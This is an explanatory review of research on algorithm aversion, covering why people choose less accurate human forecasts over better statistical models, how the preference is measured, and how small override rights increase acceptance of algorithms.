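# Algorithm aversion and the wish to override algorithms that perform better

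## What is algorithm aversion, and how is it measured?

Algorithm aversion is choosing a less accurate human forecast over a more accurate algorithmic one. In this literature, an algorithm is any fixed rule or statistical model that turns data into a forecast or a decision, from a weighted sum on paper to a modern AI system. Some researchers use "algorithm aversion" more loosely, for any preference for humans over algorithms. Researchers disagree about why people behave this way. People may overrate their own skill, distrust machines, or want to make a decision themselves even if it will be less accurate. Distinguishing these explanations takes a careful experiment.

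Suppose a university admissions officer wants to admit the applicants who will do best. She can read each file and make her own forecast, or she can use a statistical model fitted to the records of past students. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of similar choices. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory saw eight pieces of information about real business-school applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast how each applicant later ranked among classmates. After learning that a model used the same information, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would earn them money. The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, but many participants still chose the human's forecasts, especially after seeing the model make errors.

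### Why refusing the algorithm is a puzzle

Rejecting the model is notable because formulas are, on average, better than people at this kind of forecasting. As Dietvorst and colleagues recount, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954, on matters from academic performance to parole violations, and found that the algorithms outperformed the human judges. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found the algorithms about 10% more accurate on average. That lead is modest, and depending on the analysis, the algorithm did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies. But the human judges came out ahead far less often than the algorithms did.

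Formulas that outperform experts can be very crude. A linear model multiplies each cue, such as a test score or grade average, by a weight and adds up the results. In a "proper" linear model, a statistician picks the weights that best fit known outcomes. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even improper models, whose weights are equal or come from intuition, do better than expert judgment.

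One of Dawes's examples came from the University of Oregon's psychology department, where faculty rated how well 111 graduate students had turned out. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19 with these later ones, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A proper model using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38, and giving the three cues equal weight reached .48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year, so it is too imprecise to rely on by itself. Still, the formulas did better than the committee, as they usually do. Dawes pointed out that all the correlations were low, which is also typical. Even the equal-weights formula accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in how students did, so anyone who uses it will often see it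 make mistakes.

Dawes thought a crude sum could beat an expert because people are good at choosing which cues matter and at reading them, but bad at combining them. He cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom had died. Expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients had lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did.

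Judges are also inconsistent. An officer may give a good essay more weight on Monday than on Friday, or mark an ordinary file down because it follows a brilliant one. Researchers can remove this variation by fitting a linear model to the judge's past judgments, rather than to the outcomes, and using the model in the judge's place. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. Although the model is based only on the judge's judgments, it tends to be more accurate than the judge. In one study that Dawes described, it beat 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis using a personality test.

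A little arithmetic makes this less strange. Suppose that a judge's forecast is the sum of a steady policy and a disturbance that has nothing to do with the policy or the outcome. Then

correlation of judge with outcome = correlation of policy with outcome × √(variance of policy ÷ variance of policy and disturbance together)

If the disturbance makes up a quarter of the variance in the judge's forecasts, those forecasts correlate only about .35 with the outcome, while a fixed formula applying the same policy would correlate .40.

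Replacing an officer with a model of her usual policy works only if her departures from that policy are noise. If she departs from it because she has noticed something important, the model loses that information. Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping, a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than models of themselves did (74% correct against 72%). Even there, a reanalysis with rescaled financial ratios put most of the models ahead. More broadly, Dawes could find no study in which human judgment beat statistical prediction *when both used the same codable information*. That claim doesn't cover an officer who has just had a revealing phone call with an applicant's teacher, and she may be right to overrule the model.

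Professionals often don't use algorithms at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions. Some of the others may have had no suitable algorithm, or may not have known that one performs better, so the survey alone doesn't show how many were averse to algorithms. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving people a better algorithm and observing what they do with it.

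### Four measures

Studies of algorithm aversion vary a good deal in what they measure, partly because they do not all define aversion the same way. The definitions collected in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* include one from 2019 that counts people as averse if they discount advice from a computer more heavily than identical advice from a human. This definition does not require the algorithm to be better than the human, or people to choose between them.

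**Binding choice.** Participants in the admissions experiment learned that they would make ten official forecasts and earn a dollar for each one within 5 percentiles of the student's true position. Before starting, they had to choose either "Use only the statistical model's estimates" or "Use only my estimates" for all ten rounds. Their answers deserve to be taken seriously because a wrong choice costs them money. But an all-or-nothing choice can't distinguish someone who slightly prefers her own forecasts from someone who would never trust a machine. It also rules out what a lot of people would do in practice, which is to look at the model's estimate before making up their minds.

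**Weight of advice.** Here a participant makes a first estimate, sees some advice, and makes a final estimate. The measure is how far she moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used weight of advice in several experiments, including one in which people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Suppose a participant guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and settles on 151. She has moved 8 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the advice, so her weight of advice is 40%. A participant who ignores the advice scores 0%, and one who adopts it scores 100%.

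A low score is poor evidence of aversion to algorithms, because people discount almost everybody's advice. They typically move their estimates 30–35% of the way towards the advice, although moving about halfway towards one randomly chosen adviser's estimate would generally make them more accurate. Logg and colleagues therefore gave all participants the same number, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Any difference in the average weight the two groups give the number must then come from the label. If participants give it more weight when it is labelled as an algorithm's, the result is called algorithm appreciation.

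**Stated preference.** The easiest method is to ask people which source they would rather hear from, but their answers may have little to do with how they use the advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) had people forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, and in a second study they liked a mixture of the two best. These preferences did not affect how much participants revised their forecasts after getting advice. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own initial forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

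**Willingness to pay.** Unlike a yes-or-no choice, a price can show how strong a preference is. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) offered participants a series of choices between relying on their own assessment and ceding control to an algorithm, and varied the money attached to ceding control. If a person thinks she and the algorithm are equally accurate, but cedes control only once doing so pays two dollars more, her reluctance is worth about two dollars. Information about the algorithm's performance made participants more willing to rely on it when ceding control was the costlier option, but they still used it too little.

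Other experiments measure how much people will pay for advice, which they are free to ignore. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold stock-price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers, using a procedure in which participants did best by stating the most they would pay. Participants paid most for the algorithm's advice, although it was no more accurate than the rest. Once they had bought it, they relied on it about as heavily as on the experts' advice. People will evidently pay a lot for an algorithm's advice while keeping the final decision for themselves.

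### How one person can look averse and appreciative

Suppose the admissions officer trusts her own forecasts most, the model's next and a stranger's least. Her first forecast for an applicant is the 60th percentile. After seeing the model's forecast of the 80th, she moves to the 68th, which gives the model's advice a weight of 40%. If a stranger had given the same forecast, she would have moved only to the 64th, a weight of 20%. She therefore counts as appreciating algorithms on the weight-of-advice measure. But if she has to choose whose forecasts will determine her pay, she picks her own, and she counts as averse if the model is in fact more accurate, even though her trust in each forecaster hasn't changed.

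Such differences may explain some of the contradictions in the literature. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2025) starts from one of them. Feedback about results seems to turn people against algorithms when they forecast from a set of cues, as the admissions officer does, but toward algorithms when they forecast the next value in a series, such as monthly sales. But researchers had used choices to measure preferences in cue-based forecasting and advice to measure them in series forecasting, so the difference in measures might be causing the reversal.

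The officer's ranking also shows why it matters whose judgment the algorithm is compared with, because she would choose the model over a stranger. Logg and colleagues tested this comparison by asking about 400 people to estimate how a US state ranked for departing airline passengers, without showing them anyone's past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% tied their bonus to the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The two groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but participants had more confidence in themselves than in another participant. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore probably a high opinion of oneself, and an experiment that only compares the algorithm with the participant cannot separate the two.

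Algorithm aversion can disappear when people choose between an algorithm and another person, rather than between an algorithm and their own judgment. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2022), young adults chose whether to tie their pay to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference for either one.

### What a refusal reveals about control

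A person can value keeping a decision for two reasons. Its *instrumental value* is what she gains from the better result she expects if she decides herself. Its *intrinsic value* is whatever keeping the decision is worth to her apart from any effect on the expected result. Someone who chooses to drive because she thinks she is the safer driver values control instrumentally. If she would still choose to drive knowing that the other driver was just as safe, and had no other reason to drive, she values control intrinsically.

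In the admissions experiment, leaving aside every other motive, a participant who cares about expected earnings keeps her own forecasts if

what she expects to earn with her own forecasts + intrinsic value of control > what she expects to earn with the model's

Suppose the model would make three of the ten forecasts accurately enough to be paid, and she would make two. By refusing the model, she gives up a dollar on average. If she believes she would make four, she expects to gain a dollar by refusing, so she might refuse even if she doesn't value control or finds deciding a mild burden. If she knows the true figures and still refuses, something other than the expected money is worth more than a dollar to her, though it might be the fun of forecasting rather than control. The experimenter sees the same refusal and the same lost dollar in both cases. To isolate the intrinsic value of control,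 experimenters have to find out what people believe about accuracy as well as what they will give up.

Asking participants to choose between an algorithm and another person is a partial check on whether they avoid algorithms because they want to make the forecasts themselves, since they give up the forecasts either way. Dietvorst and colleagues offered this choice in the last of their 2015 studies, and people who had seen the model perform again became less willing to bet on it. A wish to make the forecasts themselves cannot explain that result.

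## Why do people abandon a better algorithm after seeing it err?

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people are willing to use an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, but are slower to give up on a person. In their example, a driver who leaves her usual route to work on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off. If her GPS had suggested the detour, she might stop using it. Their 2015 experiments tested this by varying what people had seen of the human and algorithmic forecasters before choosing between them.

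### How the five studies worked

In Study 1, the researchers randomly divided the 361 participants into four groups of about 90. The model-and-human group made practice forecasts for 15 applicants and, after each one, saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the applicant's true percentile. The human group made the same 15 forecasts but did not see the model's. The model group saw how the model performed but made no practice forecasts. The control group skipped the practice. The true percentile was based equally on an applicant's grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and success at work two years after graduation.

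Participants earned nothing for their practice forecasts. They all then made a binding choice between the model's forecasts and their own for ten paid rounds. Before choosing, they had to type out the payment rule, so few can have misunderstood it. They could not adjust the model's forecasts, a restriction the same researchers relaxed in later work.

In Study 2, all 206 participants were in the model-and-human group, but the rule for earning a bonus varied. Under one rule, they got $10 if their average error was about 4 percentiles, and $1 less for each additional 4 percentiles of error. The choice of the human over the model did not depend on any single payment rule.

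Studies 3a and 3b used an easier task and recruited participants online. People forecast US states' ranks, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers in 2011. They knew each state's number of major airports and its ranks for population, number of counties, household income and spending on domestic travel. The groups that practised saw ten cases instead of 15. Participants were paid for only one forecast, earning a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people because the researchers had found weaker results in some similar studies before 3a and wanted to rule out a fluke.

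Study 4 used the business-school applicants again, but the alternative to the model was now another participant's forecasts. For people who saw both sets of forecasts during practice, the table shows how much larger the other participant's average absolute error (the mean distance between forecasts and true values) was than the model's.

| Study | People | Task | Alternative to the model | Extra human error |
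|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Business-school applicants | Own forecasts | 15% |
| 2 | 206 | Business-school applicants | Own forecasts | 29% |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 97% |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 90% |
| 4 | 354 | Business-school applicants | Another participant's forecasts | 15% |

### What people chose

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Watching the human perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human, even though the human made larger errors.

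The model-and-human groups matter most here because their members could compare the two. Across the five studies, the model had the smaller average error during practice for 610 of the 741 people in these groups. The groups as a whole still chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. To check that the minority who had seen the human win did not alone produce this difference, Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. The difference remained in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but was not statistically significant in Study 3a (p = .11).

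The size of the effect varied across studies. Based on the published test statistics, the correlation between having seen both forecasters and refusing the model was about .38 in Study 1, .23 in Study 4, .15 in Study 3b and .12 in Study 3a. The effect was therefore weakest in the airline task (Studies 3a and 3b), where the model's lead was greatest. Perhaps participants noticed the lead and gave the model some credit for it. But the airline studies also used a different pool of people and paid for one forecast instead of ten, so the comparison is loose.

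In the admissions task, the model's advantage was hard to see. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average and their own would have earned $1.38, so refusing the model cost only 40 cents on average. These earnings imply that about 18% of the model's forecasts and 14% of theirs were close enough to be paid. Someone who practised on 15 applicants would therefore see the model come close two or three times and herself about twice. By average error, the model had beaten 61 of the 90 people in Study 1 who saw both perform. From what they had seen, many of the other 29 had no good reason to think the model was better than they were.

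This defence doesn't work for the airline task. Participants who saw both their own results and the model's missed by more than 8 ranks on average in their practice forecasts, while the model missed by a little over 4, and nearly all of them had seen the model do better than they did.

Dietvorst and colleagues do not claim that seeing errors fully explains algorithm aversion. Some participants rejected a model they had never seen make a mistake, and others kept using it after watching it make several. People might also keep using an algorithm they had seen err if it were many times more accurate than the human alternative, but algorithms rarely have an advantage that large.

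### Confidence in the model and in the human

After the choice, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 3.17 in the human group, neither of which had seen the model's results. It was 2.49 in the model group and 2.63 in the model-and-human group, which had. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts varied little across the four groups, from 2.47 to 2.70.

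A statistical analysis by Dietvorst and colleagues attributed part of the change in choices to lower confidence in the model, and none of it to higher confidence in the human. This analysis is weaker because participants rated their confidence after they had chosen and, in Study 1, after they had made ten more forecasts. Someone who had just turned down the model may have rated it low to justify that choice. Because participants were randomly assigned to see the model perform or not, the experiments leave little doubt that seeing it made people less likely to choose it, but they are less conclusive about why.

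People who had seen the model perform were, on average, about as confident in it as in the human, yet most of them bet on the human. Across the five studies, most people who gave the two forecasters equal confidence ratings chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model's results.

A person who values control for its own sake would behave this way when she is the human forecaster. But a five-point scale is too coarse to show that people saw no difference in accuracy. A participant who gives both herself and the algorithm a 3 may still think she is slightly better.

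### When the other forecaster is a stranger

In Study 4, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, rather than their own. The researchers matched each of the 354 participants with one person from Study 1 and showed them exactly what that person had seen. For instance, a participant matched with someone from the model-and-human group saw that person's 15 practice forecasts next to the model's. Each participant then tied their bonus to either the model's forecasts or their match's.

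People who had seen the model perform bet on it less here too, although neither option gave them control. Their confidence in the model was about 2.9, compared with about 3.3 among those who had not seen it perform.

Study 4 was the only one of the four studies in which seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human. Confidence was 3.11 in the control group and 2.79 among people who saw only the human's results. In the other three studies, participants were judging their own performance rather than someone else's. People may therefore seem to forgive humans partly because they are lenient towards themselves.

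Participants were also more willing overall to bet on the model over a stranger in Study 4 than over themselves in Study 1. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose own forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers ran the studies separately and did not randomly assign participants between them.

### Low tolerance, high expectations, or a belief that only people learn?

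Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. Study 3b supports this quite directly. Participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks, when it was actually 4.4, but correctly estimated their own at 8.3. Study 3a gives less clear support. People who had seen both sets of forecasts overestimated the model's error, but so did the control group, who had not seen the model at all.

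However, losing confidence faster in the model than in people need not be a bias. Participants had a lifetime's experience of human judgment but had only just encountered the model, so fifteen forecasts could reasonably change their view of the model a lot and their view of people very little.

People may have expected so much of the model that any realistic performance would disappoint them. The control group in Study 3b thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. In Study 1, people who had not seen the model perform thought about 47% of its forecasts fell within 5 percentiles of the truth, when the real figure was about 18%. Those who had seen it perform estimated 28% to 37%, so seeing its mistakes had made their beliefs about it more accurate, though their estimates were still much too high.

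Joseph Simmons, one of the researchers, gives the 2016 US presidential election as an example in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning, and critics attacked him when she lost. But candidates with a 30% chance should win about three times in ten. Simmons thinks pundits who were just as wrong were criticized less because nobody expects a pundit to be right every time.

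High expectations cannot explain everything in the 2015 data, though, because people were at least as unrealistic about themselves. The control group in Study 3b expected to rank nearly 17 states perfectly, while participants actually managed about 2. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected roughly half as many perfect predictions as the control group did, both from the model and from themselves, but only their confidence in the model was lower. In Study 3a, people who had watched the model rated how it had done compared with their expectations, and their average answers were close to the middle of the scale. They did not report being disappointed, although they may have forgotten what they originally expected.

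**People expect humans to learn from their mistakes and models to repeat them.** This makes a model's error look worse than a person's. Participants in Studies 2 to 4 compared the human and the model on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). They rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but the human better at learning from mistakes (averages from 3.67 to 3.91) and improving with practice. In the interview, Massey calls this intuition compelling but not necessarily correct, since models can improve and people often don't.

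The belief that people can improve and a model can't was a poor reason to refuse the model in these experiments. The fixed formula would not improve during the ten paid rounds, but the humans had little chance to improve either, because they got no feedback in those rounds. In Study 1, the average human error was 26.7 percentiles in practice and 26.6 in the paid forecasts.

These ratings show that people hold the belief, not that it drives their choices. To find that out, experimenters have to change the belief.

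### Giving the same advice under two labels

The 2015 studies did not directly test the claim about "the same mistake", because the model and the humans made different mistakes. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, tested it more closely by comparing human and automated advisers in a forecasting experiment. They found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. Participants also felt that they had much more in common with the human advisers, although they had no relationship with them. The experiment therefore replicates the stronger reaction to an algorithm's errors, but not an initial preference for humans.

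In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) gave participants identical advice from an adviser labelled either "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and also tested the belief about learning. The 452 online participants played a call-centre manager forecasting the number of calls on a given day. They made eight practice forecasts and then a ninth that affected their pay, which they could revise after seeing the adviser's estimate. Some participants had already watched the adviser during practice, while others saw it only in the paid round.

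Some of those who had watched the adviser saw its accuracy stay about the same throughout practice. Others saw its error fall from 12% in the first round to about 4.5% in the last. The table gives the average weight of advice in the ninth round.

| What participants had seen | "Industry Expert" | "Prediction Software" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the paid round | 58% | 75% |
| An adviser that did not improve | 64% | 40% |
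| An adviser that improved | 55% | 64% |

People who had not seen the adviser before gave the software somewhat more weight than the expert, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who had watched an adviser fail to improve gave the software much less weight than those who had not, and the expert slightly more. This is good evidence that people react differently to the same errors depending on who they think made them. The evidence that they ended up preferring the expert is weaker, because the gap between 64% for the expert and 40% for the software was only marginally significant.

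The adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the participants. When it did not improve, its average error was 5.5%, the same as that of people working alone in a pilot test. Discounting its advice was therefore not algorithm aversion in the strict sense of choosing a less accurate forecaster. Berger and colleagues also did not exclude weights on advice below 0% or above 100%, so a few extreme revisions may have shifted the averages.

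The results for the improving software are evidence against the idea that people simply can't tolerate machine error. Its average error over the eight rounds was 6.3%, worse than that of the software that did not improve, and its worst miss came at the start, when people were forming a first impression. They still gave it a weight of 64%, compared with 40% for the software that did not improve. Errors seem to matter largely for what they suggest about the next forecast. People did not give the human expert more weight for improving, perhaps because they expect humans to learn anyway, as Berger and colleagues assumed. But preferring the improving software doesn't require a mistaken belief about machines, since anyone who projected the trend forward would expect it to do better in the ninth round.

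*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies and finds that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from their mistakes. Some of the studies described an algorithm's learning to participants instead of having them watch it improve, for instance by giving statistics on past performance that improved over time. Others changed only the algorithm's name. When it was pointed out that the algorithm could learn, people trusted it more and were more willing to choose it when something was at stake. The studies covered personal and subjective predictions as well as objective ones, so the belief seems to matter well beyond call centres and airline passengers.

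### Does more experience help?

The model-and-human groups of 2015 saw 10 or 15 forecasts and then made one choice. With more time, people might learn that their own errors are worse. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, had 143 German students forecast 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. The price followed a rule that the students knew:

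price = 32A + B − 18C + 44D + random disturbance

Before each round, the students saw the values of the four factors, A to D. They could make a forecast themselves or delegate it to an algorithm that worked out the sum and ignored the disturbance. The factors alone always moved the price by less than €10, but the disturbance had a 30% chance of pushing it at least €10 the other way, so the algorithm was right 70% of the time. The researchers told the students this figure and checked that they understood it. Guessing would be right about half the time. At 50 cents for each correct forecast, a student who always delegated could expect €14, and one who always guessed €10.

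The students delegated 25% of decisions to the algorithm in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last five. After every round they learned how the price had moved, what they had earned so far and what they would have earned by always delegating. In 2015, by contrast, experience of the algorithm made people less willing to use it.

Expectations may account for the difference. Participants in the 2015 control groups guessed that the model was far more accurate than it was, so its results were bound to disappoint them. The students knew from the start that the algorithm would be wrong three times in ten, and the feedback repeatedly showed them what they lost by relying on their own guesses. They could also change their minds every round, whereas the earlier participants had to commit to a choice. No experiment has isolated these features well enough to show which of them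 mattered. Filiz and colleagues also had no comparison group without feedback, so some students may have begun delegating simply because they were tired of forecasting.

Seeing the algorithm err cannot explain why 72% of the students refused it in the first round, before any feedback, even though they knew it was right 70% of the time. Five students consistently worked out the sum themselves, which took a lot of arithmetic but didn't lower their expected pay. Most of the rest must have trusted their intuition, enjoyed guessing or wanted to make the decision themselves. At the end, about half of all decisions still went against the algorithm, and each one based on a guess lowered expected pay by about 10 cents.

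### Noticing the errors of modern AI systems

People can only hold an algorithm's errors against it if they notice them. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra as evidence that people kept preferring an algorithm's output after seeing it err, but Berger and colleagues cite it as evidence that people keep relying on incorrect advice when they can't tell it is incorrect. On this second reading, the study does not contradict the 2015 results.

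Experiments with today's AI systems support the second reading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five with an assistant based on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, participants could change their answer.

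When participants then learned the correct answer, they followed the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance started high and fell only when people learned the advice was bad. The participants in 2015 had also been fairly willing to use an algorithm until they saw its results.

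The preference for the human does not carry over so easily. In the last of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones, with feedback, and participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A mixed record, compared with a record of being right every time, hurt the AI advisers more than the human ones. This is roughly the asymmetry that Dietvorst and colleagues described, but it wasn't large enough to put the humans ahead.

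The AI's lead may come partly from how well it argues. In another of the experiments, a conversation with the assistant was far more persuasive than simply being told its recommended answer, and the linear model of 2015 could only supply a number. The participants also made the final choice themselves throughout, and never had to decide, as the business-school forecasters did, whether to let their pay depend on a model they had just seen err.

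## Do people accept an algorithm once they can adjust its forecasts slightly?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues gave some participants an override right, meaning permission to change or replace an algorithm's output before it takes effect. Nobody in the 2015 experiments had this right. Participants with an override right were far more willing to use the model, even when they could move each forecast by no more than 2 percentiles.

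The researchers had a practical reason to expect something like this. In an earlier manuscript of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues noted that people seem to think a model does better than a human on average but is too rigid to notice when its rule doesn't fit a case. People who believe this have an instrumental reason to want control, because they expect to improve the forecasts by stepping in when the model looks wrong. In the published abstract, Dietvorst and colleagues instead attribute the preference to "a desire for some control over the forecasting outcome", as opposed to a desire for more control. This sounds closer to valuing control for its own sake, and the question is whether the results support that explanation.

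### Fixed and adjustable models

In Study 1, 288 people at a university laboratory forecast the percentile scores of 20 real high-school seniors on a standardized mathematics test, given nine pieces of information about each student. They learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the records of thousands of students, that it used only the same nine pieces of information, and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Unlike the participants of 2015, who had watched the model make mistakes, they only read a sentence about its errors.

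The bonus was $5 for an average error of 5 percentiles or less. It fell by a dollar for each further 5 percentiles, so anyone whose average error was above 25 got nothing. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four rules:

- **Fixed model.** Participants chose between the model's forecasts, exactly as they stood, and their own.
- **Limited adjustment.** Participants had the same choice, but those who took the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
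- **Limited overruling.** Those who took the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts with any number they liked.
- **Free use.** Participants did not have to choose. They saw every forecast the model made and then entered whatever they wanted.

Participants under the first three rules chose once, before forecasting for any of the students. Those who chose their own forecasts never saw the model's.

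Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. That rose to 76% when they could adjust the forecasts within limits, and 73% when they could overrule the model within limits. Both of these groups made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than the group with the fixed model because more of them used the model, not because they were better at forecasting.

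People who choose a fixed model must accept its forecasts, while people who choose an adjustable one can see each forecast and then change it. Dietvorst and colleagues count both as using the algorithm, because they define use as giving its forecast any positive weight. By that definition, participants who could adjust the model used it quite heavily. Those allowed to move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average. Those allowed to overrule ten forecasts overruled 8.5 on average, and only 39% used all ten chances.

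Participants who could change the model's forecasts as much as they liked still stayed fairly close to them, differing by 8.2 percentiles on average. When people in the fixed-model group made forecasts without seeing the model's, the average difference was 18.7 percentiles. People who saw the model's forecast probably used it as a starting point and didn't move far from it. None of the participants who could adjust freely had an average error above 28 percentiles, whereas some people who forecast alone did much worse.

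Study 1 is weak evidence about why people wanted to adjust the model, because adjusting it could earn them much more money. Each percentile of average error reduced a participant's bonus by about 20 cents, so moving every forecast 10 percentiles in the right direction could add up to $2 to a bonus capped at $5. To separate the wish for control from the hope of better forecasts, the researchers had to make the adjustments much smaller.

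### Adjustments of 2 percentiles

Study 2 used the same students and the same model, with 816 participants recruited online. One group could not adjust the model's forecasts. The other three could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. If people want to adjust forecasts to improve them, many more should choose the model when the limit is 10 percentiles than when it is 2.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
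|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

Cutting the maximum adjustment people could make to the algorithm's forecasts by four-fifths made no detectable difference to their choices. Another experiment in the paper's supplement had the same result when the researchers varied how many forecasts people could overrule instead of how far they could adjust them.

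Participants also left much of their allowance unused. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5 on average. Those limited to 2 percentiles used about two-thirds of their allowance, although the other group's larger adjustments suggested they would go to the limit nearly every time. This surprised Dietvorst and colleagues, and it fits poorly with any explanation in which people badly want to correct the model and only the limit holds them back.

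### Could four cents explain it?

In Study 2, the bonus was 50 cents for an average error of 5 percentiles or less, and 10 cents less for each further 5 percentiles. That comes to 2 cents per percentile. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles can reduce its error by 2 at most, so

largest average gain from the 2-percentile right = 2 × ($0.10 ÷ 5) = $0.04

This is an average because the bonus fell in steps as error rose. Average errors of 17.5 and 15.5 percentiles both earned 20 cents, so if the model's error was the announced 17.5, a participant who reduced it by the full 2 percentiles would gain nothing. But the model's error depended on which 20 students she drew. If it was 16.5, the same improvement would bring it down to 14.5 and earn her another 10 cents. An improvement of 2 percentiles crosses a step about two times in five, so the average gain is two-fifths of 10 cents, or about 4 cents.

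To gain even this much, she would have to know for every student whether the model's forecast was too high or too low. If she moves every forecast by 2 percentiles and gets the direction right for 12 of the 20 students, her average error falls by only about 0.4 percentiles, which is worth less than a cent.

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share choosing the model by 21 percentage points. That seems a large effect for so small a gain if nobody valued control for its own sake. People who expected the fixed model to pay better would choose it anyway, so the right to adjust would change the minds only of those who expected their own forecasts to pay better, but by less than they thought the right was worth. These nearly indifferent people would have to make up 21% of all participants, or two in five of those who refuse the fixed model. Even if they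 valued the right at the full 4 cents, they would all have to expect to beat the model by less than 2 percentiles.

If participants' expectations about their own accuracy, compared with the model's, follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them would have to expect an average error within 3.7 percentiles of the model's for 47% to choose the fixed model and 68% the one they can adjust by 2 percentiles. That is a large share for such a narrow range, but it may be possible. Participants knew how accurate the model was but had never practised the task, so many might have guessed that they would do about as well as the model.

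If participants valued the right to adjust forecasts at what it was realistically worth, a gain of 0.4 percentiles, about two-thirds of them would have to expect to come within three-quarters of a percentile of the model, which is hard to believe. But people act on what they think the right is worth, and someone who is sure that she can tell when the model is wrong might well value it at close to 4 cents.

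A more serious problem for this explanation is that larger allowances barely changed the share of people who took the model. On the same bell curve, if people value the right to adjust at the most it could earn them, about 90% should take a model they can adjust by 5 percentiles, and nearly everyone should take one they can adjust by 10. But only 71% took each. The samples were too small to show that the size of the allowance has no effect. Going by the published percentages and group sizes, raising the limit from 2 percentiles to 10 could plausibly have changed the share by anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 12, but the explanation predicts a rise of about 30 points, which is well outside that range.

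The flat response therefore makes it very unlikely that people valued the right to adjust in proportion to the improvement it allowed. Other instrumental explanations are still possible. For example, expectations may not follow a bell curve. Perhaps about three in ten participants were so sure of their own forecasts that no limited adjustment would persuade them to use the model, while another two in ten had no idea whether they or the model would do better. The second group would choose an adjustable model for the slightest advantage, and a bigger allowance would then attract hardly anyone else.

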